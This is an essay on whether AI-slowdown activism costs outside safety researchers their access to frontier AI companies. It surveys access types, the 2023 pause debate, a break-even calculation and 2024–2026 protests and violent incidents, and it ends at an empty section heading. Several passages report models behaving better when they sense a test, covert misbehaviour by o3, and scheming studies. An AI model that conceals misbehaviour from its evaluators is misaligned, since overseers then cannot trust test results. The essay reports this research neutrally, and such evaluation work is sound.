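# Whether public campaigning for an AI slowdown endangers outside alignment researchers' access to AI companies

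## What outside researchers get from AI companies, and who campaigns for a slowdown

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to detect when they don't. Some alignment researchers work for frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. Others work at universities, at nonprofits or alone. These outside researchers study models they don't own, and for many projects they need the owner's help, such as permission to test a model before release, access to internal results, a co-author or sometimes a job.

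A public campaign to slow, pause or stop the development of more capable AI has grown alongside outside alignment research, and some people and organisations take part in both. One argument is that this campaign will lead companies to withdraw their help from the campaigners themselves (retaliation) and from researchers who never campaigned (spillover). The opposing argument is that companies give outsiders access largely because the public and governments press them to. How much researchers could lose depends on what companies give them now, which varies a great deal.

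### Forms of access

Researchers depend least on a company when they use open-weight models. Their developers have published the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download the model, run it and examine its internal workings. The developer cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

The strongest models are mostly closed. Customers reach them through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets a researcher's own software send prompts and collect answers. This is enough for a lot of work, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the commercial product's safety filters can hide what the underlying model is able to do, and that caps on the number of queries can leave too little data for statistically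 sound results. The public also already has access to any dangerous capability that a tester finds in the commercial product.

Companies also give researchers some free API credits, but these provide no more access than paying customers have. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits, which work only on publicly available models and expire after a year. Anthropic's similar programme, for safety and alignment research, also excludes nonpublic and experimental models.

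Pre-deployment access, meaning permission to test a model before its public release, requires the company to act before the research can start. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that before releasing GPT-5, the company gave outside testers early versions of the model, selected internal test results and, for those working on cyberattacks and biological hazards, versions with and without safety restrictions. Testers often have little time. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, testers can mostly rerun tests they already have. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

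Some testers also receive the raw chain of thought, the unedited text a model produces while reasoning, which ordinary users usually do not see. This access matters because models now often notice that they are being tested and behave better as a result. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, ran an experiment with OpenAI on the company's o3 model. When the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the model's reasoning, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) explains that this experiment requires writing into the model's reasoning, which ordinary access does not allow.

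Even the full chain of thought may not be enough. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's own study of its Mythos Preview model, in which the model put its suspicion of a test into words at a rate of 0.8%, while probes of its internal activity picked up unspoken suspicion at a rate of 6.5%. Anthropic's staff could make that comparison because they could see inside the model. Charnock and colleagues sort model access by how much of this inside view it includes:

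- **Black-box:** the tester sends prompts and reads outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought.
- **Grey-box:** the tester also gets a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and can train the model further on custom data.
- **White-box:** the tester can inspect and alter the model's internal states in full.

Access to internal documents is separate from access to models, since a company can share a model and say almost nothing about it. Evaluators want to know, among other things, how the company trained the model, which safeguards surround it and how it did in the company's own tests. The company may answer with only a yes or no. OpenAI once assured METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Outsiders sometimes see much more. Before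 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, it tried to estimate the worst a malicious user could do by retraining it. Few outsiders could have afforded to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI showed assessors its methods and results over several weeks and changed the procedure in response to their comments.

Outside researchers depend most on a company when they work inside it. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works at the company with access to some internal systems and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise during development. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (November 2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR,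 Transluce and Goodfire as the other participants.

### Joint papers, fellowships and jobs

Companies can also offer outside researchers benefits besides model access, such as co-authorship. For example, Apollo Research and OpenAI have jointly studied whether OpenAI's training methods prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

AI companies also support outside researchers through fellowships. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship offers them a stipend, a mentor from the company and API credits, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*.

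More than 200 people have passed through the Anthropic Fellows Program since early 2025, and Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time. Fellows spend four months on a project chosen from ideas pitched by Anthropic's researchers, with about $15,000 a month for computing. Most of the work needs no privileged access, since fellows mainly use open-source models and public APIs, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. The company gives them money, supervision and a possible route to a job. A company that turned against outside researchers could withdraw all of that without changing anyone's access to a model.

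### Who decides, and how access ends

Companies decide whether outside researchers get access to nearly everything beyond open weights. Apollo Research calls the present arrangement a "voluntary access paradigm". Access is voluntary when a company can choose to grant or withdraw it, and required when a law or regulator obliges the company to give it. The European code calls for companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues note that the code does not specify what that means in practice.

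OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the contract excerpts it has published require them to get its written approval before publishing anything. The contract treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, and its definition of an unreleased model includes individual snapshots. Read literally, these terms could keep a finding about an early version that never shipped secret even after the finished model goes on sale. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, and it cites reports that METR and Apollo Research published after such a review. It also offers to pay all its assessors regardless of what they find, though some decline.

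A company can usually end its relationship with an outside researcher without revoking anything. Credits expire, and researchers who want more have to submit a new application, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. A pre-deployment test covers one model, and the company can choose not to invite a tester back for the next. Account suspension is more visible. OpenAI's usage policies apply to safety researchers as they do to everyone else, which is awkward for people whose work may consist of provoking a model into bad behaviour. A researcher who thinks a suspension was a mistake can appeal through the help centre.

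Retaliation is hard to detect because withheld invitations leave no record and companies have ordinary reasons to refuse access. Charnock and colleagues list several: a tester with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and design from its outputs, an evaluator who serves several companies may carry know-how from one to another, and supervising visitors takes staff time. A refusal that follows public criticism is therefore weak evidence of retaliation by itself, and the absence of reported refusals is weak evidence that no retaliation has occurred.

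### Some kinds of research need companies more than others

Theoretical alignment research requires little beyond mathematics and time, so AI companies can't stop it by withdrawing access. One of the best-known papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Another analyses how to design an agent that will not resist being switched off.

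Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, requires access to a model's internals, but an open-weight model is often enough. Anthropic's fellows helped develop a method that traces some of the internal steps a model takes to reach an answer, and they released the tools, so others can now apply them to supported models without asking Anthropic. It is unclear how well such findings carry over to the strongest closed models. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told the news site Transformer that for some researchers, work without model access "feels like" it is less relevant. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that access also varies inside companies, and that some employees report having little more access than academics.

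Evaluators of unreleased models have no such substitute, because only the developer has the model. If the developer refuses access, the project ends. Apollo Research says it has worked with all the frontier companies on pre-deployment tests. This gives it a wide view of the field, but also makes a large part of its work depend on those companies' consent.

MIRI is at the opposite extreme and is among the most outspoken advocates of a halt. Technical research was its main focus from 2000 until about 2022. In 2024 it announced that alignment research, both its own and the field's, had gone too slowly and was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI's *Research* now describes the institute as focused on trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI, with alignment research a fairly small part of its activities. Donations and grants fund this work. MIRI (2025) expected to spend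 about $7.1 million that year and end it with $10 million in reserve, and most of its staff worked on either the communications team or the governance team.

None of that work appears to require a company's permission. MIRI does have some ties to lose, since its hiring plans for 2026 included someone to maintain relationships with allies, among them safety teams at the companies. Still, an angry company could do far more damage to Apollo Research or METR than to MIRI. Spillover matters so much to the argument because the groups with the most freedom to campaign have the least access to lose. If companies did react by restricting access, much of the harm would fall on evaluators who had not campaigned.

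### Who campaigns for a slowdown

Slowdown advocates want different things. *MIRI Newsletter 125* reports that the group Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco on 21 March 2026 to ask the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to promise to pause frontier research if every other major lab did the same. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition to the European Union, seeks a temporary pause until companies can prove to independent evaluators that their systems are safe, which would in effect give those evaluators a veto over ending the pause.

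Other campaigners want a ban. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The group's founder, Miotti (2026), demands the same of governments in a *Time* opinion piece, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, and argues against waiting for another warning. MIRI's researchers have drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes to halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI applications.

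Campaigners differ in their methods as well as their aims. Open letters and declarations are the mildest method and draw the widest support. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which supports keeping humans in charge of AI, has endorsements from ControlAI, Pause AI and the Future of Life Institute, as well as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Lobbying is quieter. MIRI's staff brief members of the US Congress, and its chief executive has testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. Campaigners also hold street protests, such as the March demonstration and another planned for 11 July 2026, which MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) advertised. A few activists have gone further and blocked the doors of company offices.

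In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026), a former full-time organiser, describes the grassroots part of this movement as small and arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety, given its urgency and potential.

By 2026 people inside the companies were asking for slower development too. In June, Anthropic wrote that a slowdown or temporary pause should be an option, so that society and alignment research could catch up with the technology. MIRI passed the statement on to its supporters and suggested they contact their political representatives. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Axios reported in "AI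 leaders beg" (December 2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the call.

Amodei opposes the general pause that several of the campaigns demand. But wanting slower development no longer sets a researcher apart from the people who grant access, so if a company does turn against a campaigner, the reason may be how far the demand goes, the campaign's tactics, or which company it singles out.

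## The two arguments as they were set out in the 2023 pause debate

In September 2023, effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, held an online debate about pausing AI development. One of the disputes was whether campaigning for a pause would lead AI companies to stop cooperating with safety researchers.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, was an obvious test case. It had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023) describes this work and appears on the website of METR, the organization that ARC's evaluation team later became. ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could survive and spread on its own, but OpenAI did not let it fine-tune the model, or train it further on data ARC chose. A model that fails such a test might pass after extra training, and at least one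 reader thought the restriction substantially undercut the result. The companies gave ARC access voluntarily, so they could withdraw it, and ARC already needed more access than it had.

### The worry

The argument against campaigning has four steps:

1. Campaigners attack AI companies in public.
2. The companies come to see safety researchers in general as part of the same hostile movement.
3. The companies withdraw voluntary access and other help.
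4. Alignment research suffers.

The clearest statement of this worry by someone who held it came a year before the debate, in the blogger Scott Alexander's August 2022 post *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander described AI companies and the alignment community as allies. He wrote that the companies funded safety teams well and gave them "access to the latest models" because they liked AI safety. If the safety side declared war, he wrote, "maybe we lose all these things". He called the case for turning against the companies "pretty slim".

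Alexander was thinking mostly of the companies' own safety teams. His worry probably applies more strongly to outside researchers, because they are easier to drop. But he offered it as a possibility and gave no example of a company doing this.

He also thought that shaming would most harm the companies most susceptible to it, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of those three had given ARC its access.

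Other people worried more about how engineers would react than about how management would. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, quotes the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected a push for regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". A commenter in another online discussion predicted that even researchers who had thought safety important would decide its supporters were out to get them, and stop helping. In this version of the argument, outside researchers could lose access without any executive ordering it, because their projects often need somebody inside the company who wants them to happen, and that person may lose interest.

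Goodwill also mattered for more than access. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which senior people in the industry signed. One participant in the debate asked whether Microsoft's executives would still have signed if protests for a pause had begun six months earlier. Nobody can know, but those signatures are a fair example of what people worried about campaigning thought they could lose.

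### Elmore's reply: pressure and capture

Holly Elmore, who had begun organising pro-pause protests that year, wrote the most direct reply. She said the fear she heard most often was that companies would stop cooperating with the whole safety community if some of its members were uncooperative. She thought that enough public pressure would instead give ARC less reason to fear a refusal, and that companies might even beg ARC to evaluate their models so that the public and the government would leave them alone.

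This challenges the third step, withdrawal. An outside evaluator's approval helps a company a lot when it is under suspicion and little otherwise. Elmore added that the companies had little reason other than goodwill to do what the safety community wanted. If she was right, ARC's access was already fragile, and keeping quiet would not have made it secure.

Elmore's model was animal advocacy, where activists distinguish an "inside game" of working within institutions from an "outside game" of pressuring them from outside. The Humane League, an animal welfare charity, negotiates with food companies but also holds protests, and more radical groups may break into farms at night to film the conditions. A company signs a welfare commitment because refusing would be worse for it. Elmore also noted that one charity was celebrating the meat producer Tyson Foods' investment in a meat-substitute startup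 while the Humane League was targeting Tyson on social media.

An alignment researcher at an AI company, also writing in the debate, agreed that this division of labour had worked elsewhere but doubted it would work for AI. The negotiators in animal campaigns belong to separate organisations, whereas many researchers working on extinction risk were employees of the companies under pressure. He also thought the method needs a simple demand, and good alignment research is hard to explain to the public. Neither objection is strong in ARC's case, because ARC was a separate organisation and "let outsiders test the model before you release it" is a simple demand that the public can easily understand.

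Pressure also has to be strong enough to move a company. Elmore cited an August 2023 poll in which 82% of American adults wanted AI development to go slowly and deliberately, and 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. Other participants warned that people agree with many things when a pollster asks. Some polls had found that almost half of American adults favoured banning factory farming, but a replication put support close to 15%. Support for a pause on AI research fell less, from 58–61% in the original poll to 51% in a replication. Those figures don't measure how many people would vote on the issue or write to a politician about it, which is closer to what a company would notice.

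Elmore also argued in her reply that researchers who depend on companies for access or a salary come to share the companies' outlook. One idea she thought the field had absorbed this way was that cooperating with companies to gain access to their models is the best way to pursue alignment. She believed this was ARC's approach, though her evidence was private conversations.

If she is right about capture, the fourth step is weaker than it looks, because dependence on the companies has already biased the research, making both the research and the access less valuable. The company researcher, by contrast, believed the best alignment work happened inside the companies, and guessed that most alignment researchers agreed. He cited the companies' stronger models and computing power, their confidential plans and the colleagues they employ. Both could be partly right. A researcher can learn things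 from an unreleased model that are available nowhere else and still hesitate to publish findings that embarrass the company. Captured researchers and sincerely persuaded ones also often behave alike, so ARC's cooperation is not evidence of capture. What ARC was willing to publish about the companies that gave it access would be better evidence.

Elmore's language has become harsher since. In later comments she wrote that effective altruists treat staying on good terms with the companies as a foregone conclusion, and that most of their reasons for dismissing a pause are about reputation and access. In The Inside View's interview *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she argues for creating stigma through large protests and advises people who care about AI safety not to work for these companies. *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* recounts that when Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at a large grantmaker,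 announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, she responded with the word "Sellout". Shapira's 2026 interview with her, *Holly Elmore Exposes AI Doom Enablers*, raises the question of whether her approach alienates allies for little benefit.

### Would companies blame researchers who did not campaign?

Spillover depends on the second step, in which a company associates campaigners with everyone else who works on AI safety. Elmore thought this fear had been more reasonable when the community was tiny, and that as more people formed their own opinions about AI risk, any one group's conduct would reflect less on the others. Her attacks on people like Carlsmith may even reduce the risk of spillover, since Anthropic would be unlikely to mistake her for their ally.

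Grace had made the related argument in 2022 that even if companies would regard a slowdown campaign by safety researchers as a betrayal, people outside the safety community also have a stake in AI and could campaign instead. She also objected to calling such a campaign "defection", because the word assumes that researchers owe the companies their silence. She argued that the honest description of the worry is "we might get punished". This answers the moral complaint but not the practical one, since she accepted that the people in control of AI development might respond badly.

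It is unclear whether the closeness between safety researchers and the people building AI makes companies more likely to link the researchers with campaigners. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a response to Alexander, argues that the two groups are philosophically much closer than environmentalists and oil companies are, because both hope for a technological utopia. Company staff who know the safety researchers can tell an evaluator from a protester, but they may also take a campaign more personally than an oil executive would.

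Elmore said that people seldom voice this fear in animal advocacy. Two people replying to her had a different experience. One had often heard that radical vegans harm the cause. The other had campaigned for years for a ban on fur farming, and people often told him straight away that they disliked "our" tactics, meaning throwing paint on fur coats and letting animals out of their cages, although his organisation had never done either.

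A similar mix-up happened in AI safety when a commenter in an online discussion blamed Pause AI for disrupting a talk at an effective altruism conference. The commenter then checked with a friend and learned that the protesters came from Stop AI. Elmore replied that she had expelled Stop AI's founders from Pause AI because they wanted to do illegal and disruptive things. A busy executive who follows these debates less closely than the commenter could make the same mistake.

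Still, these stories are about impressions, but a company deciding whether to invite ARC to test a model knows who ARC is and what it has said in public. I expect the linking step to show up more in the general mood of a company's staff than in its formal decisions about particular testers.

### Losses that need no retaliation

The company researcher mainly objected that public campaigning could damage research even if nobody took offence. He argued that companies under public pressure will do the safety work that looks good to the public rather than the most useful work. He expected safety teams to get staff and computing power for splashy announcements, and other teams to relabel popular projects as safety. At the extreme, compliance and public relations departments would replace the safety teams.

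This objection shares Elmore's premise that companies respond to pressure, but it limits what she can conclude from it. A company that invites evaluators to calm the public needs the public to know about the visit, but it can keep the visit short and show the evaluators little. Pressure could therefore bring ARC more invitations without the fine-tuning access it lacked.

Researchers can also lose access if a campaign succeeds. On 29 September 2023, Elmore ran a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office, demanding that the company stop publishing its models' weights. She discussed it the following month with Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, a conversation jacobjacob arranged. Outside researchers already had the published weights, so they risked little by annoying Meta, but they would have lost access to future models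 if Meta had agreed. The company researcher was glad of this protest because, unlike earlier ones, it did not target the most safety-conscious companies.

The timing of a pause matters for the same reason. One contributor argued that an immediate pause would force alignment researchers to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. The company researcher preferred a conditional pause, which would begin once models reached a set level of danger and end when the developer could show it had dealt with the risk. This would give researchers more time with powerful models, and he thought clearer evidence of danger would also make the public willing to pause for longer. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had declined to sign an open letter asking for a six-month pause, likewise said that a pause would have much more impact later, and that an early pause might use up the chance for a later one.

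Elmore answered that nobody knows where the last safe stopping point is, and that a pause right at the edge of superintelligence would be precarious because a single breach could be fatal. She also argued that campaigners cannot plan when they will succeed, because winning support takes an unknown amount of time. She later dismissed the idea that society gets only one chance to pause, and expected the option to become more popular as people grew used to it.

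The last of her three answers is about when to start campaigning, and on that the two sides agreed more than they seemed to. The company researcher also wanted people to push at once, through policymakers and the companies themselves, for rules that would trigger a pause later. They disagreed about when the pause should begin and whether to mobilise the public.

The case for waiting also depends on access to the newest models. The company researcher suggested, for example, pausing once a model could pass 10 of the 12 tasks that ARC's team used to test whether a model could survive on its own. That trigger works only if somebody runs the tests on the newest models and reports the results honestly. Extra years of stronger models also help outside researchers only if companies let them study those models. The argument for waiting gets weaker over time, because a pause in late 2026 would leave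 researchers with models far stronger than GPT-4.

### A break-even example

The disagreement about access can be put as a comparison of two bets. Let V be the value of the voluntary access that researchers have now, and q the chance that a campaign makes them lose it. Let W be the value of further access they might gain, and m the chance of gaining it that the campaign adds. Considering access alone, the campaign pays if

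m × W > q × V.

In an example with invented numbers, current access is worth 10 units and a campaign brings a 10% chance of losing it, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Further access would be worth 25, perhaps because it includes fine-tuning and a legal right to return. The campaign then breaks even if it raises the chance of winning further access by m = 1/25 = 0.04, or four percentage points, and any larger increase makes it worthwhile on these numbers.

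The result is sensitive to the inputs, as these further invented cases show:

| Chance of losing access (q) | Expected loss if V = 10 | Break-even m if W = 25 | Break-even m if W = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Alexander worries that q is high. Elmore claims that m is large and q is small when campaigners apply pressure, and her charge of capture is that people overestimate V. The company researcher's warning about work done for show is a reason to lower W. None of them offered numbers, and nobody in 2023 had much to base them on. The chances m and q are also linked, because a campaign fierce enough to force a concession is more likely to anger the company.

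So far the example treats researchers as one group, but with spillover, evaluators who never campaigned can lose access too. Suppose the campaigners hold 1 of the 10 units of access and these evaluators hold the other 9. With q still at 0.1, the campaigners' expected loss is 0.1 and the evaluators' is 0.9. Campaigners who compare the whole possible gain of 25 with only their own loss will go ahead whenever m is above 0.004. If m is between 0.004 and 0.04, the campaign looks worthwhile to them but leaves researchers as a whole worse off on average.

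The company researcher made a version of this complaint in the debate, objecting to people who thought alignment was probably doomed and therefore felt free to risk the work of people who disagreed.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and stay silent when speaking out would benefit researchers as a whole. An evaluator might have access worth 5, be the only one punished for speaking out, and stand to get 5 of the 25 units if the campaign worked. Its expected loss is 0.5, so if it counts only its own gains and losses, it should speak only if m is above 0.1. For researchers as a whole, speaking is worthwhile once m passes 0.02. At m = 0.05, the evaluator stays silent and the other researchers are worse off. A field like this could easily get too much campaigning from groups with nothing to lose and too little from the people whose criticism would be best informed.

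The formula also leaves out why most campaigners want a slowdown. They think it would prevent a catastrophe, and someone who believes that may accept the loss of every API credit and test invitation in the field. The example can show whether advocacy is good for access, but not whether it is good overall.

### Why few recorded cases prove little

Estimating q by counting the researchers who campaigned and then lost access leaves out the people most at risk, because researchers who expect punishment tend not to campaign.

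Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 researchers depend on a company and would each have a 30% chance of losing access if they campaigned. Another 50 have little to do with companies and would each have a 2% chance. If all 100 campaigned, about 16 would lose access. If only 5 of the dependent researchers dared to campaign, along with all 50 of the others, the expected number losing access would fall to 2.5 out of 55, or under 5%. Using that rate in the table's first case, with V = 10 and W = 25, gives a break-even m of about 0.02, whereas the correct figure for the dependent researchers is 0.12.

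People would stay just as quiet if the fear were groundless, and if nobody tested it, nobody would find out. In the dialogue hosted by jacobjacob, Elmore said the biggest obstacle to advocacy was probably people's belief that it would hurt their job prospects. She admitted she had no idea how true the belief was, though she suspected that people overestimated the danger or found it convenient. Another participant accepted that there was a case for keeping quiet to maintain access but thought it sounded like an excuse made up afterwards. Elmore also recognized that she was badly placed to learn what researchers really thought, because she suspected that many people had reservations about advocacy that they would not share with her.

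Spillover should be easier to observe than retaliation. Cautious evaluators avoid provoking companies, but Pause AI and MIRI campaigned loudly from 2023 onwards whatever ARC and its successor did. If companies punished quiet researchers for these campaigns, access should have shrunk across the field as the campaigns grew. A general expansion of access would count against strong spillover, although it could hide a few lost invitations, and access might have grown faster without the campaigns.

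The benefits of pressure are also hard to see, because a company that grants access out of fear of regulation has good reason to credit its commitment to safety instead. The most informative cases are therefore those in which someone with real access to lose openly criticised a company, or a company changed its access terms soon after a particular campaign or law.

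## Protests, blockades and hunger strikes at company offices

Most people who protest outside AI companies have no research access to lose, so their protests provide little evidence about retaliation. They provide better evidence about spillover, meaning whether companies punish quiet researchers for what other people do. If companies do this, they would likely do it after someone has chained their doors shut or threatened to kill their staff. Both happened to OpenAI between 2024 and 2026, and Anthropic had a blockade and two long hunger strikes.

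### PauseAI and lawful protest

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Holly Elmore's group, PauseAI US, is a separate organisation. In a statement reproduced alongside WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, it said that it plans protests with the authorities and any security guards on site, and that its volunteers sign an agreement to obey the law and stay nonviolent. Organisers turn away signs that show blood and assign one volunteer to keep the pavement clear.

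Protests continued in 2026, with several groups taking part. Futurism reported that nearly 200 people protested outside Anthropic in March. In July, hundreds marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, *Photos*, 2026). KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) describes an October rally at OpenAI, part of a nationwide protest that also asked Congress for regulation.

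### Stop AI's blockades and the prosecutions

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024, after Elmore expelled them from PauseAI, according to Goldman. The group demands a permanent global ban on superintelligence. Its members repeatedly blocked OpenAI's doors from October 2024 until February 2025.

The best-documented blockade took place on 22 February 2025. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business* describes how protesters locked a chain across OpenAI's front door and sat down in front of it. The company called 911 to have them removed. Police offered to let them continue a few feet away on the public pavement, and when they refused, officers cited them and cut the chain. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* points out that it was a Saturday and the offices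 were closed. The blockade therefore can't have disrupted much work.

Prosecutors charged Kirchner, Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn. The three admitted blocking the doors and wanted a trial to publicise their cause. A judge barred Reichstadter from OpenAI's premises, and police jailed him in December 2025 after he went back. Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years, was the first to stand trial. A jury convicted her on four counts in June 2026, though the judge dismissed one on free-speech grounds. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she was sentenced to 14 days, of which she would serve seven, and ordered to stay 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

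OpenAI's known involvement was small. It called the police and did not respond to KQED's request for comment. Lawyers for its chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to quash a subpoena that Stop AI's defence team had served on him while he was on stage. The court orders restricted only Reichstadter and Kaufmyn.

Stuart Russell, a prominent outside researcher and AI professor at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness for the defence at Kaufmyn's trial. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* reports that in a different case, Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI tried to exclude Russell's testimony and called him a "prominent AI doomer". Lawyers routinely try to discredit the other side's experts, so this is poor evidence that OpenAI resents his testimony for the protesters.

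Other groups used similar tactics in 2026. On 10 August, police arrested 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). Common Dreams (2026) quotes one who was worried about clean drinking water and jobs after college. Four days later, protesters in hot pink vests carried balloons into the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle (Bishop 2026, *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*). An executive annoyed by students worried about jobs and water has little reason to retaliate against alignment researchers. This fits Elmore's 2023 argument that spillover becomes less likely as the movement grows.

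### The September 2025 hunger strikes

Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters in September 2025. He delivered a letter asking its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop frontier development immediately. Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began fasting outside Google DeepMind in London, as The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported. Trazzi asked only that Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, publicly promise to release no new frontier models if rival companies promised the same. Particle.news' *Hunger Strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind Push for Coordinated Pause* reports that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. Trazzi ended his strike first, and Reichstadter ended his after 30 days.

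Many people consider Anthropic more careful than its rivals, so it may seem an odd target. One commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy* thought this was a reason to choose it, because many of its employees care about safety and would argue about the man at the entrance. The commenter also guessed that OpenAI, after the blockades, would have removed him sooner. Scott Alexander had worried in 2022 about this kind of shaming, which targets a company because its staff care about safety.

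Some employees seem to have welcomed the protests. In his retrospective, *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, Trazzi mentions internal support from DeepMind staff. This is weak evidence against Steven Byrnes's prediction that a push for regulation would make AI researchers see safety people as enemies. But Trazzi was describing his own protest, and employees who disliked it had little reason to tell him.

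People who shared the strikers' fears also criticized the strike. Mikhail Samin talked to Reichstadter before it began and was not convinced by his reasoning. In *Action is better than inaction*, Samin argues that a hunger strike shows the public that someone is very frightened, when people need to hear that scientists think AI might kill everyone, and why. His objection is about persuasion and does not depend on whether researchers need anything from AI companies.

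### Threats and violence

On 21 November 2025, callers told San Francisco police that Kirchner had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people". OpenAI told its employees in the city to stay inside. According to WIRED, the company circulated three photographs of the suspect and told staff to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid wearing clothes with its logo. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing when Goldman wrote about the case the following April.

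Stop AI said that Kirchner had assaulted another member earlier that week in a dispute over money. It had expelled him, informed the police and warned security staff at the major American AI companies. PauseAI US condemned the threat and said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group was founded. It acknowledged one joint protest with Kirchner in February 2024, before Stop AI existed. Stop AI's statement ended with "We WILL win", which one reader called really inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people were afraid of being attacked.

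On 10 April 2026, someone attacked Altman's home with an incendiary weapon. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder.

Moreno-Gama had used both groups' public forums. PauseAI condemned the attack and said that he had never held a role in the group. He had posted 34 messages on its chat server in about two years. PauseAI had flagged one of them as "ambiguous" but found no explicit call to violence, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Stop AI said that he had asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was firmly told yes, and stopped posting.

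San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, called for reflection on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes critically about these groups, told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence but that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young, anxious followers. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it would be wrong to blame violence on the groups' mere existence and warned that ignoring their concerns could feed resentment. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

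If Weiss-Blatt is right, even law-abiding campaigns make companies' offices somewhat less safe, while Sizemore's view implies that such campaigns make the offices safer. Two cases are too few to show which effect is larger.

In a public statement quoted by KRDO, OpenAI called a robust debate of ideas "an important part of a healthy democracy" and condemned violence against anyone, regardless of which side they were on. Internally, its security team asked staff not to let anyone follow them through the doors and told them to expect more police and guards around the office that day.

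### Anthropic in November 2026

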